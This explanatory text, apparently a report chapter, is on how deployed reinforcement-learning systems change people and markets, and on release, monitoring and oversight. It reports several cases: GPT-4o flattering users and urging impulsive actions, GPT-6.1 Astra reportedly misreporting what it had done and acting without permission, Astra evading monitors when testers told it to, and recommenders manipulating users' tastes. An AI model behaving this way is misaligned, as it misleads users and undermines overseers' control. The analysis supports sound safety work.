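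Creators adapt as well. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that creators learn which messages spread and gradually change what is available for anyone to read. This is a case of exogenous feedback. A trial on a few thousand users will miss it, because creators keep writing for the ranking that everyone else still sees.

Rivals may also deploy systems of their own. A bidding agent that wins cheap advertising space from slower competitors loses that advantage when they buy agents too, as may have happened in Alibaba's test with a thousand adverts.

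Finally, some people may gain at the expense of others. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a French scheme that helped young graduates find work. After eight months, the people it helped were more likely to have a stable job, but partly because they got jobs that other job seekers would have had, and the scheme had very little net benefit. An ordinary trial would overstate the benefit of such a scheme because it would count those jobs as gains.

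### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general way to describe models that change what they predict. They judge a model by its *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a person's characteristics and outcome, and ℓ for the size of the model's error. The formula uses D(θ), the population that exists once the model is in use, whereas an ordinary accuracy test uses a fixed population D.

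Their example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it thinks likely to default, which makes default likelier. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that

actual default rate = 8% + 0.2 × predicted default rate

If the bank predicts that 8% of borrowers will default, 9.6% do. The bank retrains on the new data and predicts 9.6%, and then 9.92% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the outcome settle at 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining no longer changes it. An analyst who checked its accuracy would find nothing wrong, yet a fifth of the defaults happen because of the bank's predictions.

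Retraining settles down only if people's responses are mild enough. With 1.2 in place of 0.2, every round would push the default rate higher. A stable model is not always the one with the smallest error. In another of their examples, a model predicts a coin toss and its prediction biases the coin. The model with the smallest error makes more extreme predictions than the outcomes justify, because they bias the coin further and make the tosses easier to predict. A system can therefore reduce its errors by making people more predictable.

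The theory assumes that releasing the same model always produces the same population, whatever people experienced before. That simplification is reasonable for a bank with new applicants each year, but less so for a feed that the same people read every day.

### How a system can profit from changing its users

A system that plans ahead can gain from changing its users even without reducing any error. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated an RL system that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user has a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. Users who see articles from the opposing side become more attached to their own, and their chance of clicking can rise as high as 75%.

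Suppose that ten right-wing articles were enough to bring this user to the maximum. The system then has two obvious strategies:

- Recommending 30 left-wing articles earns 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average.
- Recommending 10 right-wing articles and then 20 left-wing ones earns 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks.

Provoking the user raises the system's return only if that return counts at least 19 recommendations. A bandit would never recommend the provoking article, since it has the lowest immediate reward.

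Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning agent, which estimates the return from each action in each situation, and it learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out what they liked and the second quarter mostly showing them right-wing articles. It exploited polarisation with every type of user except the centrist. But the researchers had built the polarisation rule into the simulation, based on studies of social media. The result shows that an ordinary RL algorithm can find and use such a weakness if people have it, but not whether they do.

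*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a different mechanism. Its simulated users drift towards tastes that the feed makes easy to satisfy. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The paper compares a short-sighted recommender with an RL one and scores the items users chose in three ways.

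| Engagement, judged by | Short-sighted | RL | RL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The tastes the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The RL recommender got the most engagement and shifted users' tastes furthest, so far that their original selves would have got nothing from what they now chose. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction but less far, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it. For the last column, Carroll and colleagues added the two lower rows to the reward. The system then stayed much closer to users' original tastes but lost 30% of the engagement, which is more than the slight loss the researchers describe.

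Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to change people, and that not every real setting is like this. The two simulations show that the incentive exists and that standard algorithms can act on it. How strongly it affects a deployed system depends on how easily real people's tastes change and on how far ahead the system looks, which was only hours for YouTube's recommender.

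### Whether a changed preference is a harm

The table also shows why it is hard to decide whether users lost anything. RL served them better than the short-sighted system when judged by their tastes at the time, but worse when judged by their original tastes. When a policy changes what people want, whether its net social effect is positive or negative can depend on whether it is judged by their earlier or later preferences.

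Neither a user's final tastes nor their original tastes are a safe guide on their own. A system judged only by final tastes could replace everything a person cares about and still score perfectly, as long as they ended up satisfied. But if only original tastes count, a music app does harm when it turns a pop fan into a jazz lover. Carroll and colleagues try to avoid this dilemma by asking how tastes would have developed with random recommendations, as a stand-in for having no recommender. A random feed isn't neutral either, and they present a large departure from this baseline as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm.

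Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a related remedy, which rewards the system for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's earlier interests. The system would then gain nothing by changing those interests, but it would keep showing the old material to someone who had become interested in politics on their own.

Looking at how the change came about seems more promising. A user who was shown good jazz, and could easily have kept listening to pop, has less reason to complain than one the system made angry because angry people click more. Reviewers can ask whether the system hid alternatives or relied on false material, and whether users who learn what happened approve of it. This test is also imperfect, since people tend to approve of the opinions they now hold.

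### Experiments on real feeds

Surveys cannot show whether feeds change the people who use them. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Heavy use may have led them to prefer algorithmic feeds, or people who already prefer those feeds may use social media more.

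Experiments can separate the two explanations. The table lists four that changed feeds and then measured political attitudes.

| Experiment | Change | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed replaces algorithm | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | A third less from like-minded sources | Around the election | None detected on eight measures |
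| X, 2024 | Hostile political posts moved down or up | 7 days | Feelings about the other party 2.11 points warmer or 2.48 colder, out of 100 |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | On: 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on current issues. Off: none detected |

The two 2020 experiments took place during the US presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* found that seeing less content from their own side did not make people less polarised. The experiment had 23,377 participants, enough for precise estimates.

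*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the X experiment in which people felt less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts. The experiment had 1,256 participants, and *Science* published the paper in 2025. The researchers changed exposure to hostile posts directly, cutting it by 91% in one group, which may be why they found an effect when broader changes to the feed had none. Participants also felt warmer toward the opposing party, and the researchers compare the size of this effect with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. But its 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, and the final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

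*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on the null results. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and grouped them by the feed they had used before. Turning the algorithm on for people new to it increased their engagement and moved their opinions to the right on policy priorities, the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Turning it off for people who already used it did not move their opinions back.

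Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they then kept following. They calculated that, after the experiment, the chronological feeds of people newly exposed to the algorithm would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. The explanation fits the data, but participants had chosen their original feeds, and people who turn the algorithm off may also respond to it differently.

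The 2020 results are therefore good evidence that removing the algorithm for three months does not make people who have used it for years noticeably less polarised. They do not exclude an effect from when those people first joined. They also do not exclude effects on less settled opinions, since Gauthier and colleagues, too, found no change in partisanship or in hostility between parties. Milli and colleagues point out that the study by Guess and colleagues does not address whether ranking changes what people post.

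All four experiments concern rankers, so they cannot show how far a system that planned to move opinions would get.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

A pricing system that works well on its own may harm customers when every firm has one. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had Q-learning agents compete on price in a simulated market (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). Each agent saw the previous period's prices, chose its next price from a list of 15 and received its own profit as the reward. The agents could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

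The researchers measured the result as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the main set-up, each unit costs 1 to make. Two competing firms would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each per period, while two firms acting as a monopoly would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.34 each. The agents earned roughly 0.32 each, a profit gain of about 85%. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

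When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both returned to high prices over the next few periods. This response makes undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels hold together.

Critics doubt that this would happen in a real market. The agents typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. At one price an hour, 500,000 periods would take 57 years. A firm could train its agent in a simulator first, but the simulated rivals might behave differently from the real ones.

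Another criticism is that high prices may result from a failure to learn rather than a learned strategy. An agent that stops exploring too early may never discover that undercutting would be profitable. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) blame imperfect exploration for results that look like collusion. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* that prices stayed high when agents learned only from the prices they had charged. When the agents also calculated what other prices would have earned, prices fell to about the competitive level.

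Customers overpay in either case, but the cause affects whether better algorithms would lower prices. High prices caused by poor exploration should disappear as firms improve their algorithms, because each firm would gain by correcting the mistake, but high prices that rivals defend by retaliating against price cuts could persist.

Later research weakens the reassuring reading. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved that Q-learning can learn a cooperative strategy under broad conditions, although their proof covers a game with only two actions in which the learner plays against itself. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, concerns a seller whose algorithm does nearly as well over time as the best fixed price would have done. If a second seller then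 sets prices that earn it a good profit against that algorithm, prices end up near the monopoly level. Neither seller threatens to retaliate, so an inspector who looked only for retaliation would miss this.

### Margins at German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to estimate the software's effect.

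"Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market," a 2020 working paper, reports that adopting algorithmic pricing software raised German gas stations' margins by about 9% on average, but had no effect on the margins of stations without local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by about 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption.

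An ordinary trial would miss this pattern. A station that tested the software for three months while its rival set prices by hand would have found no effect on margins. The pattern also suggests that competition weakened, because software that only predicted demand better should have helped stations without competitors too.

The study does not establish that RL was responsible, since the researchers could not see how the software worked. Software can also raise prices without learning anything. If a shop's program matches any rival's price within minutes, the rival gains nothing by cutting its price, because it would win no customers before the shop followed. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) analyses such rules. Services that recommend prices to many competing landlords may raise rents by pooling the landlords' information, again without RL. In *Algorithmic Collusion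 by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that ready-made chatbots, when told to set prices, quickly reached prices above the competitive level. The chatbots did not need hundreds of thousands of periods to do this, but they were not using RL to learn from the market.

There is little direct evidence on RL itself. Among Rawat's field cases, only Tmall's system sets shop prices directly, and its published tests did not include competing RL systems.

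### Keeping a group on the old policy

A company can look for slow effects by keeping a *holdout group*, a random set of users, often about 1%, who stay on the old policy for a year or more after launch. Pandora's experiment shows why the duration matters.

Google used a related method to measure how users' attention to adverts changes. It showed two groups different adverts for some time, then showed both the same ones, so that any remaining difference in clicking came from what users had learned. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Focusing on the Long-term* that people who had seen poor adverts learned to ignore adverts in general. Google then halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages.

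The company has to choose the holdout group before launch. If it gives everyone the new system and then switches it off for a few, it repeats the design that found nothing in 2020, and it will miss any effects that persist after the system is switched off.

Even a good holdout group is affected by how the new policy changes the market. Its members read posts by creators who have adapted to the new ranking and pay prices that rivals have adjusted, so comparing them with everyone else misses those effects. The old policy may also get worse over time if nobody retrains it, which makes the new one look better by comparison. If the new policy turns out to be clearly good, the company has to justify withholding it from the group.

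### Predicting the long term from the short term

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, offer a way to avoid waiting. It combines several short-term measures, called *surrogates*, into a forecast of the long-term outcome:

1. In older records, estimate how the long-term outcome Y depends on the surrogates S. The forecast E[Y | S] is the *surrogate index*.
2. Run a short trial and calculate each person's index from their surrogates.
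3. Subtract the average index in the control group from the average in the treated group.

In a test on a job-training programme in California, employment over the first six quarters was enough to predict the programme's average effect over nine years.

The key assumption is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. Suppose that each extra day per week that people use an app has been associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance that they are still customers a year later. A new notification policy raises use by half a day per week, so the index forecasts a gain of 5 points. But if people open the app more because of annoying notifications, and some later delete it for the same reason, the true effect could be negative. The policy would then affect retention through annoyance as well as through days of use, which violates the assumption. Adding the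 number of people who turn off notifications as a surrogate would help, but only if analysts anticipate the problem. The method also requires that the past relationship between the surrogates and the outcome still holds for the people in the trial.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from 14 days of data with effects measured at day 63. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but most changes have no clear effect, which makes agreement easy. Of the changes that were clearly beneficial at day 63, the forecasts identified only 65% to 79%, depending on the forecasting method. Two months is also a short period for testing forecasts of long-term effects.

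RL makes the key assumption less likely to hold, because a system rewarded for raising the surrogates may do so in ways that never occurred in the older records. Like a user survey, a surrogate index is therefore safer as a check on a policy than as its reward.

### Randomising whole markets

Researchers can measure a policy's effects on competitors and bystanders by assigning whole markets to it. In the French job scheme, Crépon and colleagues randomly chose whether to offer help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible job seekers in each of 235 areas, and then randomly selected the individuals. They could then compare people without help in areas where many others got it with people in areas where nobody did, which showed the jobs that the first group had lost to others.

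A dispatch company could vary the share of drivers under a new system in the same way. Precision then depends mostly on the number of markets, so a company with millions of users in 20 cities may still get only a rough answer. The markets also have to be separate, as cities are for taxis. Creators on a video app make videos for the whole country or the whole world, so their audience can't be divided into separate markets.

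A shop cannot test the most important effect of pricing software, which is what happens when its rivals use it too, because it cannot make them adopt it. A vendor that supplies several competing shops could randomize when it sells the software to each one, but the likely harm from that experiment is higher prices for people who never agreed to take part.

### Simulating the response

Where no experiment is possible, developers can simulate how people and rivals would respond. Before releasing a pricing agent, a firm can have copies of it compete with each other and with other common algorithms. If prices rise well above the competitive level in most of these simulated markets, the firm has a warning that a trial against today's rivals would not give.

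Carroll and colleagues propose the same for recommenders. They used records of past recommendations and choices to train a model of how users' tastes change, then used the model to predict the effects of unreleased policies. Their users were simulated, so they could check the predictions. The model ranked the policies correctly, with the penalised RL recommender well above the unpenalised one. But when they trained the unpenalised recommender inside the learned model, the model gave it a total score of 7.17 across the three measures in the table, while its true score was 3.36. The model made its largest error on the most harmful policy, and with real users nobody could have checked that error against a true score.

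## Release, monitoring and withdrawal

Past records, trials and simulations don't reveal every harm, so the first months of real use are also a test. Developers can limit the damage by releasing a policy gradually, deciding beforehand what would make them stop, and keeping the old policy ready to restore.

### A release procedure

A careful developer would take these steps:

1. Write down the conditions for release before seeing the results. A dispatch company might require that completed trips rise and that complaints rise by no more than 2%.
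2. Expose people in stages. In healthcare, Zhao suggests starting with a *silent deployment*, in which the system makes recommendations that nobody acts on, followed by limited use and then a controlled study.
3. Choose measures that can stop the rollout, and set a threshold for each. Zhao's list includes how often the policy takes each action, outcomes for subgroups, and how often staff overrule it.
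4. Record the probability of each action when the system chooses it.
5. Keep the old policy in working order and practise going back to it.
6. Name a person who can order the return at any hour, without asking whoever is responsible for revenue.

Analysts need the action probabilities for importance sampling, but developers can easily neglect to record them because the product works without them. If the policy has since changed many times, it may be impossible to reconstruct them. Zhao also wants developers to report the conditions under which the system could not act. Adding a little randomness to the system's actions in safe situations makes the records more useful for evaluating other policies.

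Going back to the old policy does not undo the effects of the new one. Drivers are still where the new dispatcher sent them, and in the experiment on X's feed, people apparently kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to. A rehearsal of the rollback should therefore test how the old policy performs in the situations the new one leaves behind.

### What each stage can reveal

Suppose a service has 10 million users and a new policy can cause two harms, one affecting 1 in 10,000 users and the other 1 in a million.

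| Share of users | People | Expected cases of the commoner harm | Expected cases of the rarer harm | Chance of at least one rarer case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The 1% stage would almost certainly produce cases of the more common harm, and stopping the release at that stage would limit the harm to about 10 people instead of 1,000. If the company goes straight from 1% to everyone, it will probably see the rarer harm only after full release. A 10% stage might produce one case, but the company could easily dismiss a single case as coincidence.

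A stopping rule also has to allow for harms that would happen anyway. If 1 user in 10,000 would have been hospitalised under the old policy, the 1% stage will include about 10 hospitalisations even if the new policy is harmless, and about 20 if it doubles the risk. A rule that stops the rollout at 16 cases would stop a harmless policy about 5% of the time and one that doubles the risk about 84% of the time. This test needs fewer people than the trial described earlier because the other 99% of users provide a precise estimate of the normal rate.

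Checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. A test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 14% when results are checked five times at even intervals. That may be acceptable for a safety measure, since a false alarm only delays the release. Ending a test early because the benefits look good is a worse idea, since those benefits may be due to chance.

Each stage must also last long enough for slow harms to appear.

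### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew because it flattered users. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

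An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' votes, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If w is the weight on votes, the total rewards are

candid: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The candid answer scores higher until w reaches one third, after which the flattering one does. Several changes that each shift the balance slightly can therefore look harmless when engineers test them separately but reverse the model's behaviour when combined.

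OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. The company had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI decided to release the update because of the positive test results, despite the expert testers' impressions.

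The live test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it measured votes, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, and votes had just become part of the reward. A model trained to win votes should do well on such a test even if its answers have not improved.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, it was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

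About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a trial release to 1% of them would have reached 5 million people. But a longer trial with the same measures might only have produced more positive votes. OpenAI needed a rule for stopping the launch based on either a measure of flattery or its testers' doubts.

Afterwards, the company promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when live tests look good
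- add tests for flattery to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even small updates, along with their known limitations

### Whether the changes worked

The best evidence that safety problems can stop a release is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. In 2025, OpenAI said that its tests for deception had mostly tracked progress and had not directly blocked launches. In September 2026, it cancelled Astra, which was due for release in October, because the model was less safe than its predecessor in some respects. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI was willing to give up an improvement, since the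 model was also reportedly less prone to laziness.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must now pass before the company's own staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. The company introduced these measures after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. When it announced Astra's release, OpenAI said a group of testers would get access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first.

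Problems can still get through, as a less serious case shows. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company had offered a "Nerdy" personality and trained it with a reward that happened to favour metaphors about such creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the other responses.

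The habit also spread to responses without that personality, partly because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. The company first measured the increase in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1 and complaints from users, but did not find it alarming. When it removed the reward in March 2026, GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a habit of giving false reassurance could spread the same way, and withdrawing the original model would not remove it from models trained on its outputs.

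It is less clear whether OpenAI has fixed flattery itself. According to *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian press report from PCWPlus, the company was still putting more effort in October 2026 into getting ChatGPT to disagree with users when it should. The vote-based reward may also be only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured flattery at successive stages of training in several open models and found that it generally increased most during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before any training on preferences. If GPT-4o is similar, removing the votes from its reward would leave much of the problem.

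OpenAI can now stop a launch because of a fault it has decided to measure. The goblins and the flattery in 2025 both got through because nobody was measuring them.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

Staged release works best with a frozen policy, because the policy that reaches everyone is the one that passed the earlier stages. The developer can also treat each retraining as a new release. But a frozen policy becomes outdated, and the people it serves badly have to wait for the next version.

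A policy that keeps learning after release adapts sooner but is harder to test. Cursor releases a new version of its coding model about every five hours, or roughly 34 a week. If a harm appears after a week of use, engineers may not know which version caused it.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a new version passes if it causes at most 1% more harm than the version before it. Every version could pass and the harm could still double after 70 versions, which would take about two weeks at one version every five hours. The developer should therefore compare each version with a fixed reference policy as well as with its predecessor.

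Users can also corrupt a policy that keeps learning after release. Meta designed its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to learn from people's feedback, so it needed a filter to detect users who deliberately gave bad feedback.

A company can compromise by letting a copy of the policy learn in the background and releasing a frozen version only after that version passes the tests. The released policy then adapts more slowly, which matters little if conditions change over weeks. Continuous learning is easier to defend when mistakes show up quickly and do little lasting damage, and when something outside the learning system limits what it can do.

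### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's system for cooling data centres has limits of that kind. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the system takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It then picks the settings that should use the least energy within the safety limits. Rawat doesn't count this as a documented use of RL, and the description fits a predictor combined with an optimiser at least as well as it fits RL. The safeguards would suit an RL controller too, because they don't depend on how the system chooses its settings.

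The system discards low-confidence actions. It checks the action it chooses against limits set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes smoothly and automatically to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes. Operators can also switch the AI off at any time, and the ordinary rules that run most industrial cooling then take over.

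The local check is valuable because it does not rely on the AI's predictions. If the AI wrongly predicts that a setting will keep the servers cool, the local system can still reject that setting for breaking a limit. Neither check helps if the limits are wrong.

Google reported that the energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when autonomous control began, and about 30% below after nine months. Over roughly the same period, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The system learned, for instance, to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which surprised the operators.

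These figures, from 2018, compare the data centres with their own past performance, so other changes in equipment or workload could account for some of the gain. They also cover only cooling. If cooling used a tenth of a data centre's electricity, a 30% saving would cut the total by 3%.

Google accepted smaller savings to keep the system within narrow limits, and planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. Wider limits let the system take actions it has never tried, so each widening needs the same staged testing as a new policy.

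### Oversight when decisions are too many to review

The first version of Google's cooling system, in 2016, only made recommendations, and operators decided whether to carry them out. The operators found that this took too much effort and asked whether the system could act by itself. A cooling system that makes one decision every five minutes makes only 288 a day, so approving each decision is even less realistic for a system as busy as DiDi's.

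Besides setting limits and investigating cases that look wrong, people can review a random sample of decisions. If they find no faults in a sample of 3,000, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions is faulty. But a system that makes 10 million decisions a day could still make nearly 10,000 faulty ones daily, so reviewers should also look at complaints and at decisions close to a safety limit.

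For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses software to monitor all sessions in which the model uses tools. Inside the company, the monitors can page staff, who can then stop the work. When harmful sessions are rare, most alerts may be false. Suppose 100 of 10 million sessions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms and 90 true ones, and staff may stop taking the alerts seriously. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

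Keeping a person in charge of each decision does not guarantee good oversight either. Zhao points out that clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore a system's advice, so patients receive the combined policy of clinician and machine. If clinicians accept nearly everything because they are tired or trust the system too much, their approval adds little oversight. A hospital should record how often clinicians overrule the advice and what happens to patients when they do. A rate close to zero could mean the advice is excellent or nobody is checking it.

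### Reward Reports and BlenderBot 3

Overseers also need to know what the system is meant to achieve and what its developers expected. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) developed the Reward Report into a template with six sections and filled it in for several systems. Its main example is BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in August 2022.

| Section | What developers record | Entry for BlenderBot 3 |
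|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | Meta AI; training began in June 2022; no single contact for feedback |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, the measures kept outside it, and known failures | Conversing well and learning from users, with the priority between them unsettled; votes on messages; share of messages on unsafe topics |
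| Institutional interface | Who is affected, what explanations they get, and how they can object | Users can see whether a reply drew on a web search or memory; they can object only by voting a message down or giving feedback |
| Implementation | How the reward, data and algorithm work | Meta will retrain on user feedback but does not specify when; the entry on measurement is blank |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how far to trust them | Paid testers preferred it to earlier chatbots, but their conversations had only 15 messages |
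| System maintenance | When to revise the report, what would force an early revision, and a log of changes | No schedule or triggers; no updates as of January 2023 |

The measures kept outside the reward are especially useful because developers also have to explain why they left each one out and why it needs watching. OpenAI had no such measure for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update.

According to the evaluation section, users reacted positively to only about 4% of messages from the largest version of BlenderBot 3 and flagged about 1% as off topic. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that people vote mainly on exceptionally good or bad replies, so the chatbot could be much less helpful than the votes suggest. This warning also applied to GPT-4o, because OpenAI added the same kind of vote to that model's reward more than two years later.

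A user would also learn from the gaps in the table that Meta had not stated what would lead it to take the chatbot offline, or who could veto its public operation. Meta had already published a good deal about the model, but documentation that describes a model at one moment does not necessarily cover these questions.

There is little evidence that companies use Reward Reports to run their products. The researchers wrote the BlenderBot 3 report themselves, with help from Meta's team. The Reward Reports website offers a template and invites contributions but lists no company that has adopted the reports. Some companies publish similar material. OpenAI's document on GPT-6 Astra has a dated log of changes, including a correction to the health test results, but its training section does not list the reward signals or their weights.

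### The objection that documents change nothing

A company can fill in every section honestly and carry on as before. The GPT-4o case supports this objection, because OpenAI's public Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter users. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from those it had written down. OpenAI concluded that, besides stating its goals, it needed strong tests of whether its models met them.

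Gilbert and colleagues intend the Reward Report to be harder to ignore than a one-off statement. Developers set dates for revising it and name events that require an earlier revision, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold or a demand from a group with the power to order an audit. At each revision, they compare what happened with what they predicted and log what they changed and why. Outsiders can then see whether a known problem led to a change.

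An example report describes a hypothetical system that smooths motorway traffic by guiding self-driving cars. In the report's log, engineers discover that the system considers too short a stretch of road, consult California's transport agency and extend the stretch from 500 to 800 metres. The example shows how a report could lead to a better design, but the deployment is invented, so it is not evidence that real companies would respond this way.

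The answer is convincing only if someone can act on the triggers. A threshold in a Reward Report does little if the team that wrote it can raise or ignore it. It is more effective when crossing it automatically restores the old policy, just as Google's cooling system ends AI control when a limit is broken. A legal duty to monitor also makes it more effective if it lets an outsider demand an explanation.

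## Law and outside scrutiny

A company that releases an RL system usually decides for itself whether the benefits justify the harms, and it has reason to decide in its own favour. Suppose the system earns the operator G and costs other people H. If the operator expects to pay for a share q of that harm, releasing the system is profitable whenever

G > q × H

If an application gains its operator 10 million and causes 15 million in harm to others, society loses 5 million, but the operator still profits as long as it pays for less than two-thirds of the harm.

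The operator also holds most of the evidence, including the logs, the reward weights and the results of its own tests, while an injured user knows only what happened to them. Laws can make the operator pay for more of the harm or disclose its evidence, and some give the decision to someone else.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need outside approval and AI that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, which could cover a dispatcher like DiDi's. A video feed is usually not high-risk.

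*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not mention benefits, and legal scholars disagree about whether "acceptable" lets a provider count them. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats the missing risk-benefit analysis as a gap in the Act. This matters in medicine, where a 1% chance of serious side effects may be acceptable in a treatment for septic shock but not in one for a mild headache.

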